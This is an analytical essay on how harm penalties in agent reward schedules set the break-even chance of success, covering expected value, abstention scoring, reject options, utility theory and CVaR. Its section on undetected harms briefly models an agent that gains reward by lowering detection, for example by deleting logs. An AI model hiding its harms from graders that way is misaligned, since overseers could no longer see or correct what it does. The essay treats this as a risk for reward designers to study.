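# Penalty size and the chance of success: when a reward makes a risky action pay

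## How a reward schedule ranks outcomes and what the ranking leaves open

Developers train many AI agents by scoring the outcomes of their actions. A reward schedule assigns a number to each kind of outcome, such as finishing the task, giving up or breaking something. Most sensible schedules rank safe success highest and harm lowest. Whether an agent should take an action that will probably succeed but might do harm depends on how large the penalty for harm is relative to the odds of success, so the ranking alone does not settle it.

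Take an agent whose task is to free up space on a server. One command will do it. The command works 80% of the time, and 20% of the time it destroys data that somebody needed. The agent can also stop and report that it did not finish. Here are two schedules that its developers might have used:

| Outcome | Mild schedule | Severe schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Safe success | 1 | 1 |
| Stopping and reporting | 0 | 0 |
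| Harmless failure | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Harm | −1 | −20 |

Suppose the agent runs the command a hundred times. Under the mild schedule it earns 80 for the successes and loses 20 for the destroyed data, which leaves 60, or 0.6 per run. Stopping earns 0, so the agent does better to run the command. Under the severe schedule the same hundred runs earn 80 and lose 400. That comes to −3.2 per run, and the agent does better to stop. Yet both schedules rank the four outcomes identically. (A harmless failure, say a command that exits with an error and changes nothing, cannot happen in this example, but it has its place in the ranking all the same.)

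The per-run figures are expected values: multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results.

- Mild: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6
- Severe: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−20) = −3.2

At these odds, the command and stopping have the same expected reward when the penalty is 4. This is a special case of a general formula that relates the penalty to the break-even chance of success.

### The agent and its training

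A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers add ordinary code that writes the prompts, runs the tools the model calls and passes the results back. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this code a harness. *Aegis* (2025), a study of how such agents fail, describes the resulting loop. After getting a task, the agent reasons about it, may call a tool (to delete files, for example), reads the result, and repeats these steps until it decides to stop.

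An agent can stop at any turn of the loop, and developers can make this option explicit. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) does this by adding instructions to the prompt. Under the stricter instruction, the agent must quit if it cannot rule out negative consequences for any action open to it. The instruction includes no probability, so read literally, it applies to a one-in-a-thousand risk as much as to the 20% risk above.

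Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A language-model agent usually works through a task with its tools, and then a verification function checks the state of the environment and returns a number, the reward (*Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, 2025). Training changes the agent's policy. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) defines a policy as a mapping from each state to a probability for every available action, and the return as the sum of the rewards along the way. Learning algorithms look for a policy whose expected return is as high as possible. For the kind of agent discussed here, *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) formalises the language model itself as the policy. Training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely and the others less so.

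Expected return is an average, so the hundred-run sum is the right calculation for this type of learner. An average also combines good and bad runs, so enough successes will offset any finite harm.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a training method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, recurs throughout the evidence. The model attempts the same task several times, and GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this makes an attempt's score entirely relative to the other attempts at that prompt. GRPO also divides the result by the spread of rewards within the group, which can erase much of the difference between a small penalty and a large one.

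### Order and distance

An ordinal ranking lists outcomes from best to worst without giving the distances between them. Cardinal size refers to those distances. The units are arbitrary. Multiplying every number in the mild schedule by ten and then adding five makes safe success 15, stopping 5 and harm −5, but leaves every choice unchanged. Only the relative distances matter. In the mild schedule, harm is as far below stopping as success is above it, while in the severe schedule it is twenty times as far below. We can therefore fix safe success at 1 and stopping at 0, so that schedules differ only in the penalty, written H.

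The ranking alone is enough to choose between actions when the agent knows for certain what each will lead to. It is also enough when one gamble is at least as likely as another to reach every level of the ranking, and more likely to reach some level. For example, a command that works 90% of the time and destroys data 10% of the time beats the 80/20 command under every schedule that ranks success above harm, and so does a command that works 80% of the time and otherwise fails harmlessly. The ranking doesn't settle the choice when the risky action can turn out either better or worse than the safe alternative, as when the agent must choose between running the command and stopping.

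Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) formalise this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They ask what a learning algorithm could infer about the true reward from unlimited amounts of various kinds of data. Error-free comparisons between pairs of outcomes give their order but not the distances between them, which Skalse and colleagues note is not enough to find the best policy in environments where chance plays a part. Choices between gambles are much more informative. If a person's preferences between any two gambles are known and consistent, they fix the whole scale apart from the harmless multiplying and adding shown above, a result that goes back to von Neumann and Morgenstern.

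Some researchers have proposed ordinal rewards, which rank outcomes without assigning them numbers. *Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning* (2019) observes that learned behaviour is sensitive to reward values, so designers should not set them arbitrarily. It argues that mistakes are easier to fix with ordinal rewards, because the designer only has to correct the order rather than search for the right numbers.

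*Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Joppen and Fürnkranz, 2021) illustrates the drawback of using only the order of outcomes. A medical treatment can leave a patient healthy, unchanged or dead. Any numbers assigned to these outcomes imply how many cures would offset one death. Joppen and Fürnkranz first describe an algorithm that uses only the order and picks whichever action more often gives the better result. It treats the patient whenever treatment succeeds more than half the time, so, as they point out, it would accept deaths in 49% of cases. Applied to the server, the same rule runs the command at an 80% chance of success and would still run it at 51%, whatever the data was worth.

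Their remedy is a second algorithm that brings back some notion of distance. The designer marks certain distinctions as more important, and the algorithm discards actions that do significantly worse on those before it considers finer differences. This avoids setting a rate of exchange between cures and deaths, but only because the algorithm won't trade one for the other. If "harm or no harm" is the most important distinction, then with enough data the algorithm will reject the 80/20 command and also a command that destroys data once in a million runs. Few people would want that much caution in an agent that has to get anything done. So a rule without numbers still implies an attitude to risk, often a rather extreme one.

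### Why designers often fix only the order

One reason is that people find it easier to say which of two things is better than to say by how much. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each had 100 participants, some of whom gave numerical answers while the others picked the larger of two. Comparing produced fewer errors and took less time in all seven. For distances between cities, comparisons had a 17% error rate and a median time of 84 seconds, against 46% and 305 seconds for numerical answers. For advertising taglines, the error rates were close, at 29% and 31%, and "error" meant disagreement among participants because the true quality of a tagline is unknown.

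These results are a good reason to collect comparisons when the goal is an ordering. They are weaker support for ignoring how far apart the items are, because Shah and colleagues converted the numerical answers into orderings before counting errors. Shah and colleagues also stress that a single comparison carries only one bit of information. Knox and colleagues write that people struggle to score a driving trip in a way that fits utility theory, but that judging one trip better than another is "sometimes easy".

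In principle, one can work out how far apart outcomes are in value from a large number of comparisons, if raters make mistakes in the right way. The standard Bradley–Terry model assumes that raters disagree more often about outcomes that are closer in value, so one can infer the distance from how often they disagree. Skalse and colleagues confirm that unlimited comparisons with this sort of noise contain cardinal information, but they add that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise.

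For severe harms the method looks unworkable in practice. Suppose raters prefer safe success to stopping 73% of the time, which is a distance of 1 in the Bradley–Terry formula. A penalty of 10 would then mean that about one rater in 22,000 prefers destroyed data to stopping, and a penalty of 20 would mean about one in 485 million. No dataset could be large enough to distinguish those rates. Whitfill and Slocum make the same objection in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025). Nearly everyone will prefer a text without an obvious spelling error, and nearly everyone will prefer accurate health information to dangerous advice, so the model treats the two improvements as equally important. They add that real datasets usually hold only one comparison for each pair of responses, which gives no rate of disagreement.

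Whitfill and Slocum also prove that no algorithm using only ordinal comparisons can always pick the model its developer would prefer. In their example, one model corrects a critical medical error, worth 100, and a rival makes two stylistic improvements, worth 0.2 each. The rival is ahead two to one if only wins are counted.

Their alternative is to ask people what they would pay for an improvement. Five labellers gave more than 25,000 such judgments and reported that each took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. A model trained on these answers predicted held-out answers with 56% less squared error than a model trained on comparisons. Some of that advantage comes from the test itself, because the held-out answers were also statements of willingness to pay. The labellers also did not spend real money. Still, the extra effort seems small enough that difficulty alone does not justify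 never asking how much better one outcome is than another. A halfway option is already common. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) notes that preference datasets increasingly record degrees of preference, although these are still ordered categories and a method has to learn where the boundaries between them lie.

The other reason for fixing only the order is that many graders return only pass or fail, which can lose part of the order as well as the distances between outcomes. The verifier in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), for instance, gives 1 if an answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise, which is natural in mathematics. On the server task, a grader that checked only for safe success would give 1 for that outcome and 0 for stopping, failing harmlessly or destroying the data. The command would then have an expected reward of 0.8 and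 stopping would have 0, and the command would remain the better choice at any chance of success above zero.

The general reward formula in the survey by Zhang and colleagues has a similar gap. It rewards completing the task and making progress along the way, gives zero otherwise, and has no separate term for harm. A designer can include harm in the task reward, and the survey explicitly excludes training for human values from its scope.

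Rewards designed for safety account for harm, but not always for its extent. In *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), one component makes two yes-or-no checks, whether the agent asked the user to confirm before using a sensitive tool and whether it used the tool. The reward in OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) is zero for any truly unsafe output, however helpful. Severe violations therefore all receive the same lowest reward, even if some are more harmful than others.

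Other designers write the reward numbers by hand, which sets the distances between outcomes whether or not they had gambles in mind. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training safer agents, scores finished runs against a rubric, subtracts 0.6 if the reasoning trace is empty, and gives −0.5 to any run that never reaches a proper end. A finished run with no reasoning and a rubric score below 0.1 therefore ranks below an unfinished run.

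### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory describes the choices of an ideal agent that knows the odds and maximises expected reward without error. Auditing a published reward function means calculating which gambles it favours. Knox and colleagues do this by finding the crash probability at which driving has the same value as leaving the car parked. Neither method involves observing how a trained system behaves.

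Training experiments show what a model learns from a given schedule, which can differ a good deal from the behaviour with the highest expected reward. One reason is that rare harms may not occur in the sampled attempts. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 attempts per question. If a command did damage once in a hundred runs, about 53% of groups that size would contain no damage, and the size of the penalty would have no effect in those groups.

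Behaviour tests give a trained model a choice, often with the odds and penalties stated, and record what it does. They can show whether its choices change as the penalty grows, but not which part of its training is responsible. Reports on deployed agents involve real data and real losses. But a report of one deleted database does not include the times the same command did no damage, so the odds the agent faced usually remain unknown.

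## Theory: how penalty size sets the break-even chance of success

Suppose a risky action leads to safe success with probability p and otherwise to harm. With success fixed at 1 and stopping at 0, the expected value of acting is p − (1 − p)H, so acting beats stopping when

p > (1 − p)H

Adding pH to both sides gives p(1 + H) > H. The agent should therefore act only if

p > H / (1 + H)

The fraction on the right is the break-even probability. With a penalty of 4 it is 4/5, or 80%, which is why running the 80/20 command had the same expected reward as stopping. It is 50% under the mild schedule (H = 1) and 20/21, or about 95.2%, under the severe schedule (H = 20).

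Odds are sometimes easier to work with than probabilities. Dividing the first inequality by 1 − p gives p/(1 − p) > H, so successes must outnumber harms by more than H to one. The penalty H is the number of successes needed to offset one harm. If a developer sets it at 20, twenty cleared disks offset one destroyed dataset.

The chance of success to compare with the break-even probability is the chance that the agent completes every step needed to earn the reward of 1. If a task takes ten commands, each with a 1% chance of causing harm, the agent completes all ten safely 90.4% of the time. At a penalty of 9, the break-even probability is 90%, so the task is barely worth starting. With an eleventh command, the chance of success falls to 89.5%, and the agent should not start, even though each command is 99% safe.

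### Confidence targets

A designer can also start from the other end and choose the chance of success below which the agent should hold back. This is a confidence target, written t. Setting t = H/(1 + H) and solving for H gives

H = t / (1 − t)

| Confidence target t | Penalty H | Penalty if the target is half a percentage point higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.02 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 3.08 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 9.53 |
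| 0.99 | 99 | 199 |

Raising the target by half a percentage point hardly changes the penalty at the lower targets, but raising it from 99% to 99.5% roughly doubles the penalty, from 99 to 199. A designer who can't say which of these two levels of confidence an agent should have before it touches a production database therefore can't choose between the two penalties.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) apply this formula to factual questions. They argue that language models keep guessing partly because most tests reward it. A typical benchmark gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". The penalty and the break-even probability are then both zero, as they were for the pass-or-fail grader on the server task. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked grade answers as simply right or wrong. They propose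 adding a sentence to each question that states the confidence target t, the penalty of t/(1 − t) for a mistake, and the score of zero for "I don't know". They note that some human exams already work similarly, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

Their preprint gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but it should be 3 (0.75/0.25). A penalty of 2 makes answering worthwhile above 67%, so a model given both numbers would have contradictory instructions whenever its confidence lay between 67% and 75%. The preprint also reverses the rule in one sentence, which has the model abstain when its chance of being correct is *greater* than the target. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, uses 3 and notes that the 2 is a misprint. Moon also describes a different scoring rule from the 2026 version by Kalai and colleagues, in which a correct answer earns 1,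 a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t.

That form leads to the same choices, because subtracting t from all three scores and dividing by 1 − t turns them into 1, −t/(1 − t) and 0. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses another version, with 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. At t = 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85.

The versions stop being interchangeable when someone adds up scores from questions with different targets. At t = 0.99, a wrong answer loses 99 points on the penalty scale, which can outweigh the scores from hundreds of easier questions. On the scale that runs from −t to 1 − t, a wrong answer loses 0.99 and a correct answer earns only 0.01. A developer who trains one model on many targets has to choose between these scales, and the break-even formula does not help with that choice.

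Kalai and colleagues say that the ideal penalty might reflect the likely real-world harm of a mistake, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the question, the application and the users. They would accept somewhat arbitrary or even random targets, as long as the instructions state them. This is reasonable for a test of whether a model can follow a target, but less satisfactory for an agent with access to somebody's files, because the penalty then has to represent the damage a mistake would do. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that a single fixed penalty gives a single threshold, which is one reason to train models on many stated targets.

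### Chow's reject option

The rule is much older than language models. In 1970 Chow worked out when a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, should decline to decide. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of the research that followed, gives the usual costs as 0 for a correct prediction, 1 for a wrong one and some value c in between for declining to decide. A prediction with a chance p of being correct has an expected cost of 1 − p, so the classifier should predict when p is above 1 − c.

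We can convert these costs to penalties by treating them as negative rewards, then shifting and rescaling them so that a rejection is worth 0 and a correct prediction is worth 1. A wrong prediction is then worth −(1 − c)/c. The example in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses c = 0.2, which gives a threshold of 0.8 and a penalty of 4, the same as in the break-even case for the server command.

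The survey adds that with these costs, the cost of a rejection must be below 0.5, the average cost of random guessing between two categories. Equivalently, the penalty H must be above 1. At any lower penalty, an agent with two possible answers never gains by abstaining, because one of the two is always at least 50% likely to be right. With four possible answers, the penalty must exceed 1/3.

*Classification with Rejection* observes that, under Chow's rule, the exact probability of being right is irrelevant once it is clearly on one side of the threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. An agent can therefore follow the rule with rough estimates as long as most of its decisions are not close to the threshold. At a threshold of 0.99, though, every action that is between 95% and 100% safe is fairly close.

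### Better alternatives and harmless failures

Many actions can fail without doing damage, and agents often have something better to do than stop. Let s be the chance of safe success and h the chance of harm. In the remaining cases the action fails harmlessly, which for simplicity is worth 0. Let a be the value of the safe alternative. The risky action has an expected value of s − hH, which is higher than a as long as

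H < (s − a) / h

This is the penalty above which the agent does better to choose the safe alternative than to take the risk. Setting a = 0 and h = 1 − s reduces it to the two-outcome rule.

Take a version of the server command that works 70% of the time, exits with an error 25% of the time and destroys data 5% of the time. Suppose the agent could instead delete only the temporary files it had created itself, which frees a little space and is worth 0.2. The limit is (0.7 − 0.2)/0.05 = 10, so it takes a penalty above 10 to make the agent leave the command alone. Now suppose it could move large files to a backup disk, which is slow but frees most of the space and is worth 0.6. The limit falls to (0.7 − 0.6)/0.05 = 2. If the alternative were worth more than 0.7, no penalty would be necessary at all. (Scoring harmless failure at −0.2, as in the earlier schedules, lowers the two limits to 9 and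 1.)

Developers can therefore discourage a risky action by improving the alternative, such as by giving the agent a backup tool or a quick way to reach the user. They can also undo this benefit by scoring the alternative too low. If the schedule gives 0 for moving the files when the result is worth 0.6, the limit goes back up to 14. A penalty of 5, which would be more than enough with an accurate score, is then far too small. Raising the penalty above 14 would correct this choice, but it would also make the agent less willing to take risks in tasks where no good alternative exists.

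### Harms that go unnoticed

A grader can penalise only the harm it detects. If the command frees the space and also deletes a file that nobody looks for until next month, the run will probably count as a success. Let d be the share of harms that the grader detects, and suppose it scores the others as successes. The expected reward of the risky action becomes s + h(1 − d) − hdH, and the limit becomes

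H < (s + h(1 − d) − a) / (hd)

With the 70% command, an alternative worth 0.2 and half of all harms undetected, the limit is (0.7 + 0.025 − 0.2)/0.025 = 21. The penalty applies half as often, which doubles the limit from 10 to 20. The other 1 comes from the reward for success, which each undetected harm also earns.

| Share of harms detected | Limit if the alternative is worth 0.2 | Limit if the alternative is worth 0.6 |
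|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 2 |
| 90% | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 21 | 5 |
| 10% | 109 | 29 |

If the limit with perfect detection is L, the limit with detection d is (L + 1 − d)/d, which is a quick way to fill in such a table. The limit grows without bound as d approaches zero, and when d is zero no penalty has any effect.

The calculation assumes that the agent cannot influence d. If it can, a larger penalty also gives it more reason to avoid detection, because it earns 1 + H more when a harm goes undetected. Suppose a penalty of 25 is enough to deter the command when the grader catches half of all harms. An agent that could cut detection to 10%, perhaps by deleting logs, would expect 0.7 + 0.045 − 0.005 × 25 = 0.62 from the command, about three times what it would expect from the safe alternative.

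False alarms limit how large the penalty can usefully be. If a grader mistakenly reports harm in 5% of runs and the penalty is 21, an action that always succeeds and never does harm earns 0.95 − 0.05 × 21 = −0.1, so the agent does better to stop. With a penalty of H, a perfectly safe action becomes unprofitable once the false-alarm rate exceeds 1/(1 + H). A very large penalty can therefore compensate for poor detection only if the grader almost never raises false alarms.

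### Agents that misjudge the odds

The formulas also assume that the agent knows its chance of success. Stefánsson's *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* describes choices under risk as those where the decision-maker knows the relevant probabilities, or at least finds it suitable to act as if she did. An agent at a command line usually has only an estimate, which can be systematically wrong.

Suppose the designer wants the agent to act only when it is more than 90% confident, and correctly sets the penalty at 9. The agent puts its chance of success at 95%, but the true figure is 80%. By the agent's estimate, acting is worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, but its true expected value is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1. So even with the correct penalty, the overconfident agent will act and lose an average of one success's reward per attempt.

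A penalty above 19 would stop this agent. It would also stop a well-calibrated agent (one whose 90% estimates come true about 90% of the time) from taking actions with a 92% chance of success, which the designer wanted it to take. If the overconfident agent's estimate were 99.9%, the penalty would have to exceed 999 to stop it. Overconfidence needs a separate remedy, such as more accurate estimates or an outside check. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* similarly notes that its scoring rule provides an incentive but does not ensure that the model's estimate of its chance of success is accurate. The reject-option survey also warns against using Chow's rule when the confidence scores are themselves estimated from data.

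Moon's results suggest that the problem is serious in small models. Moon tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions. When instructed never to abstain, they got between 35% and 61% right. Yet in nine of the 12 versions, at least 84% of the confidence ratings were 90% or higher. With a target of 0.75, all 12 scored worse than they would have by abstaining every time.

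Moon cautions that a negative score alone doesn't show whether a model lacked knowledge or made bad decisions. To gain from a stated threshold, a model must be able to abstain, usefully estimate its chance of success, and compare that estimate with the threshold. The comparison can fail even when the estimate is sound. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models' stated confidence stayed about the same when penalties rose, and that a worse sense of uncertainty did not explain their failure to abstain.

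Reinforcement learning can correct some of this, because it uses the rewards the agent receives and doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence. An agent that repeatedly loses 1 on one type of command should learn to avoid that type. This helps less with unfamiliar commands, where the agent has no record of losses.

### How choices between gambles reveal a penalty

So far the penalty has been a given. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem of 1947 shows how to derive it from a person's choices. It concerns someone whose preferences between gambles satisfy four axioms:

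- *Completeness*: of any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C.
- *Independence*: if they prefer A to B, they also prefer a coin flip between A and C to a coin flip between B and C.
- *Continuity*: if they rank success above stopping and stopping above harm, there is some probability q at which they are indifferent between stopping for certain and a gamble that gives success with probability q and harm otherwise.

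Such a person chooses as if every outcome had a numerical utility and they were maximising its expected value.

By the continuity axiom, stopping is exactly as good, for some probability q, as a gamble that succeeds with probability q and otherwise causes harm. This q is the indifference probability. If success has a utility of 1 and harm 0, the gamble has an expected utility of q, so stopping must also have a utility of q. Subtracting q from each utility and dividing by 1 − q restores the scale where stopping is 0 and success is 1. Harm then has a utility of −q/(1 − q), so the penalty is q/(1 − q), as in the confidence-target formula. Asking designers how sure the agent should be before it runs the command is the same as asking for their indifference probability.

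Each additional outcome requires one more question. With four outcomes, and success and harm as the fixed points, a designer has to answer one question about stopping and one about harmless failure. A designer who agreed with the mild schedule would give indifference probabilities of 50% for stopping and 40% for harmless failure, while one who agreed with the severe schedule would give 95.2% and 94.3%. The designer is free to choose the values of the best and worst outcomes, and the answers then determine the values of the others.

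A single question about a gamble can separate the mild schedule from the severe one, which comparisons between certain outcomes cannot do. If a designer would rather have the agent stop than run the 80/20 command, their penalty is above 4. If they would let it run a command with a 95% chance of success, their penalty is below 19. Their answer at 90% then shows whether the penalty lies between 4 and 9 or between 9 and 19, and further questions can narrow the range until the designer's answers become inconsistent.

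People's preferences may not stay consistent when the harm is severe. To distinguish a penalty of 1,000 from one of 10,000, a person must treat a 99.9% chance of success differently from a 99.99% chance. In a discussion of the continuity axiom under the LessWrong post *why you must maximize expected utility*, one commenter doubts that people have consistent preferences about rare, bad events. This is one reader's opinion, but it is hard to dismiss when the chance of failure is this small.

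### What preference data leave out

The preference data that developers usually collect compare finished responses to the same prompt, not gambles. Whitfill and Slocum connect their impossibility proof for such data to the theory of gambles by assuming that the developer's preferences between whole models satisfy the four axioms. A model is in effect a gamble because nobody knows which prompt will come next, so choosing between models means weighing a gain on one prompt against a loss on another.

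Training makes these trade-offs anyway. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out examples through a run of direct preference optimization, a common method that fits a model to comparisons. The overall loss, a measure of error, fell, but it rose for 27% of the prompts.

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, treat a pretrained model as a collection of strategies and further training as learning which strategy to use for each query. They show that even with unlimited, error-free comparisons available on demand, for any pretrained model and any training algorithm there is some set of true values for which the trained model falls short of the best achievable one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. They report that an impossibility result also holds when the comparisons contain Bradley–Terry noise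 with linear scores.

A small example in the same work illustrates the mechanism with three queries and three strategies. The model can't tell the queries apart, so it has to use one strategy for all of them. One of the strategies is a compromise that isn't the best for any single query but has the highest total value. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which in this setting amounts to an election by ranked votes, picks a different strategy. With one choice of parameters, that strategy has a total value of 2, while the compromise has 2.7.

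An agent that checks for backups before deleting anything makes this sort of compromise. It is slightly slower on nearly every task but much better on the rare task where the backup is missing. A person who compares individual runs will usually prefer an agent that skips the check.

Zhao and colleagues write mainly about reasoning habits such as backtracking, and they allow that the problem may not affect safety training. That seems plausible for refusals, where the response itself usually makes clear whether it is the better one, but careful tool use looks more like backtracking. The theorem is also a worst-case result. It shows that some set of values makes any comparison-based method fail, but not how often real values do so.

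### Harms that should have no price

Many people would say that no number of successes could make up for some harms, such as a death. They would refuse a gamble that risked such a harm, however likely success was, unless it was certain. This attitude violates the theorem's continuity assumption, so no finite H can represent it.

A developer might try setting an infinite penalty for harm. Every action with any chance of harm then has an expected value of minus infinity, so the agent has no reason to prefer a one-in-a-billion risk to a one-in-two risk. Stopping can be risky too. For example, if the agent stops and leaves a disk full, a database can crash and become corrupted. When every option carries some risk of harm, the reward gives the agent no basis for choosing between them.

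A strict priority on safety, which Joppen and Fürnkranz's second algorithm approximates, avoids this by using success only to break ties between chances of harm. *VNM expected utility theory*, another LessWrong essay, covers Hausner's lexicographic utility, which works this way. But suppose the agent can migrate the data to a larger disk, with a 99% chance of success and a two-in-a-million chance of harm, or leave the full disk alone, with no chance of success and a one-in-a-million chance of harm. Under strict priority, the agent leaves the disk alone. Even with a penalty of 100,000, the migration would have the higher expected value, at 0.79 against −0.1. Exact ties between chances of harm almost never occur, so success would hardly ever count, and the decision would depend on differences between tiny probabilities that nobody can estimate reliably.

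Defenders of a finite penalty for harm can add that developers already accept some risk when they release an agent. If developers knowingly let it act with a one-in-a-million chance of harm for the sake of one ordinary success, they act as if H were below about a million. This is a good argument against anyone who releases agents while claiming to give safety strict priority.

It does not answer every version of the objection. The agent cleared disks for twenty people but destroyed someone else's data, and expected reward adds up gains and losses without regard to who bears them. Accepting a small risk does not obviously mean agreeing that the benefits to others would compensate the victim. Some objectors may refuse to compare the outcomes at all, denying completeness instead of continuity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* notes that many people do not consider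 completeness a requirement of rationality. It adds that most decision theorists ask only that a person's preferences could be completed without breaking the other requirements. A person may be able to defend refusing the comparison, but a training algorithm needs a number for every outcome that occurs.

Developers can limit harm without setting an exchange rate for it. They can withhold permission to run certain commands, which works when they can list the dangerous ones in advance. They can cap average harm, or the average over the worst cases (CVaR). They can also set a probability floor, say one in a million, and have the agent ignore any smaller risk while giving strict priority to avoiding larger ones. The agent would then accept a risk just below the floor for a trivial gain but refuse one just above it for an enormous gain. A floor that applies to single actions is also easy to get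 around. A thousand commands with a risk of 0.9 in a million each would all pass, although together they carry a risk of about one in 1,100. The floor would therefore have to apply to the whole task, or to everything the agent does over a longer period.

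## Theory: CVaR and limits on expected harm

An agent that maximises expected reward will accept any finite harm if enough successes come with it. Developers who dislike this can have the agent maximise its average reward over only the worst cases, which is called conditional value at risk (CVaR). Alternatively, they can keep average reward as the goal and cap the average amount of harm. Somebody must still decide how bad a harm is under both approaches, though the decision takes a different form in each.

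### Value at risk and CVaR

Suppose that an agent's runs have ten equally likely outcomes, with these rewards:

−3, −1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1

The average reward is 0.2. Value at risk (VaR) at level α is the smallest reward x such that at least a fraction α of runs earn x or less. At α = 0.2 it is −1, because two outcomes in ten are −1 or lower. CVaR is the average reward over the worst fraction α of runs, here (−3 − 1)/2 = −2. At α = 1, CVaR equals the ordinary average, and as α shrinks towards 0 it approaches the worst outcome.

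Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2014) point out in *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs* that VaR does not reflect how bad the outcomes beyond it are. If the worst outcome were −300 instead of −3, VaR at 0.2 would still be −1, while CVaR would fall to −150.5.

Sometimes the edge cuts through an outcome. The worst 25% of ten outcomes is two and a half of them, so CVaR includes half of the third-worst: (−3 − 1 + 0.5 × 0)/2.5 = −1.6. A formula by Rockafellar and Uryasev covers such cases. For rewards, Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, give a version equivalent to

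CVaR = the maximum over b of { b − (average shortfall below b) / α }

The shortfall is the amount by which a reward is below b, or 0 if it isn't. Here are three values of b at α = 0.25:

- b = −1: only the worst outcome falls short, by 2. The average shortfall is 0.2, and the expression equals −1 − 0.2/0.25 = −1.8.
- b = 0: the shortfalls are 3 and 1. Their average over all ten outcomes is 0.4, which gives 0 − 0.4/0.25 = −1.6.
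- b = 1: the shortfalls are 4, 2, 1 and 1. The average is 0.8, which gives 1 − 0.8/0.25 = −2.2.

The maximum is −1.6, as in the direct calculation, and the b that attains it is the VaR. (Notation varies. Chow and Ghavamzadeh work with costs and use α for the share of cases outside the tail, so their 0.9 corresponds to 0.1 here.)

### The server command under CVaR

Let the command earn 1 with probability p and −H otherwise. Stopping earns 0 for certain, so its CVaR is 0 at every level. If the chance of harm, 1 − p, is α or more, the worst fraction α consists entirely of harm. CVaR is then −H, and the agent stops. If harm is rarer than that, successes fill up the rest of the worst fraction, and CVaR is

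[α − (1 − p) − (1 − p)H] / α = 1 − (1 − p)(1 + H)/α

This is at least 0 when

p ≥ 1 − α/(1 + H)

An agent that maximises expected reward tolerates a chance of harm of up to 1/(1 + H). CVaR multiplies that tolerance by α. An expected-reward agent with a larger penalty H′ would make the same choices if 1/(1 + H′) = α/(1 + H), which gives

H′ = (1 + H)/α − 1

Under the mild schedule (H = 1), the break-even probability rises from 50% to 95% at α = 0.1, as if the penalty were 19.

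| Penalty H | Break-even probability, expected reward | Break-even probability, CVaR at α = 0.1 | Equivalent penalty H′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 95% | 19 |
| 4 | 80% | 98% | 49 |
| 20 | 95.2% | 99.5% | 209 |

CVaR changes how many successes it takes to offset one harm, but the designer still has to choose the harm penalty H. A designer who has set α = 0.1 but hasn't decided whether H is 1 or 20 can't say whether the agent should run a command that works 97% of the time. If harm and stopping both score 0, as they do with a pass-or-fail grader, no outcome is worse than stopping, so CVaR gives the agent no reason to stop, however likely harm is.

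### Tasks with many steps

Most agents take many actions in a run. Developers can apply CVaR once, to the total reward of the run (static CVaR), or reapply it at every step to the value of what may come next (nested CVaR).

Static CVaR can lead an agent to abandon its own plan. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives an example, adapted here to the server. The agent's first command has a 90% chance of freeing the disk, which is worth 2. Otherwise the command stalls, and the agent can either stop and earn 0 or retry. A retry has a 90% chance of earning 1 and a 10% chance of earning −2.

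Before the agent starts, the worst tenth of its runs are the ones that stall. If it plans to stop after a stall, its CVaR at 0.1 is 0. If it plans to retry, its CVaR is (0.09 × 1 − 0.01 × 2)/0.1 = 0.7, so it plans to retry. But once the command has stalled, an agent that recalculates CVaR at 0.1 looks at the worst tenth of retries, which all earn −2, and it stops. *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (2011) describes the general problem of a decision-maker who would consider Y riskier than Z in every situation that could arise tomorrow, yet considers Z riskier today.

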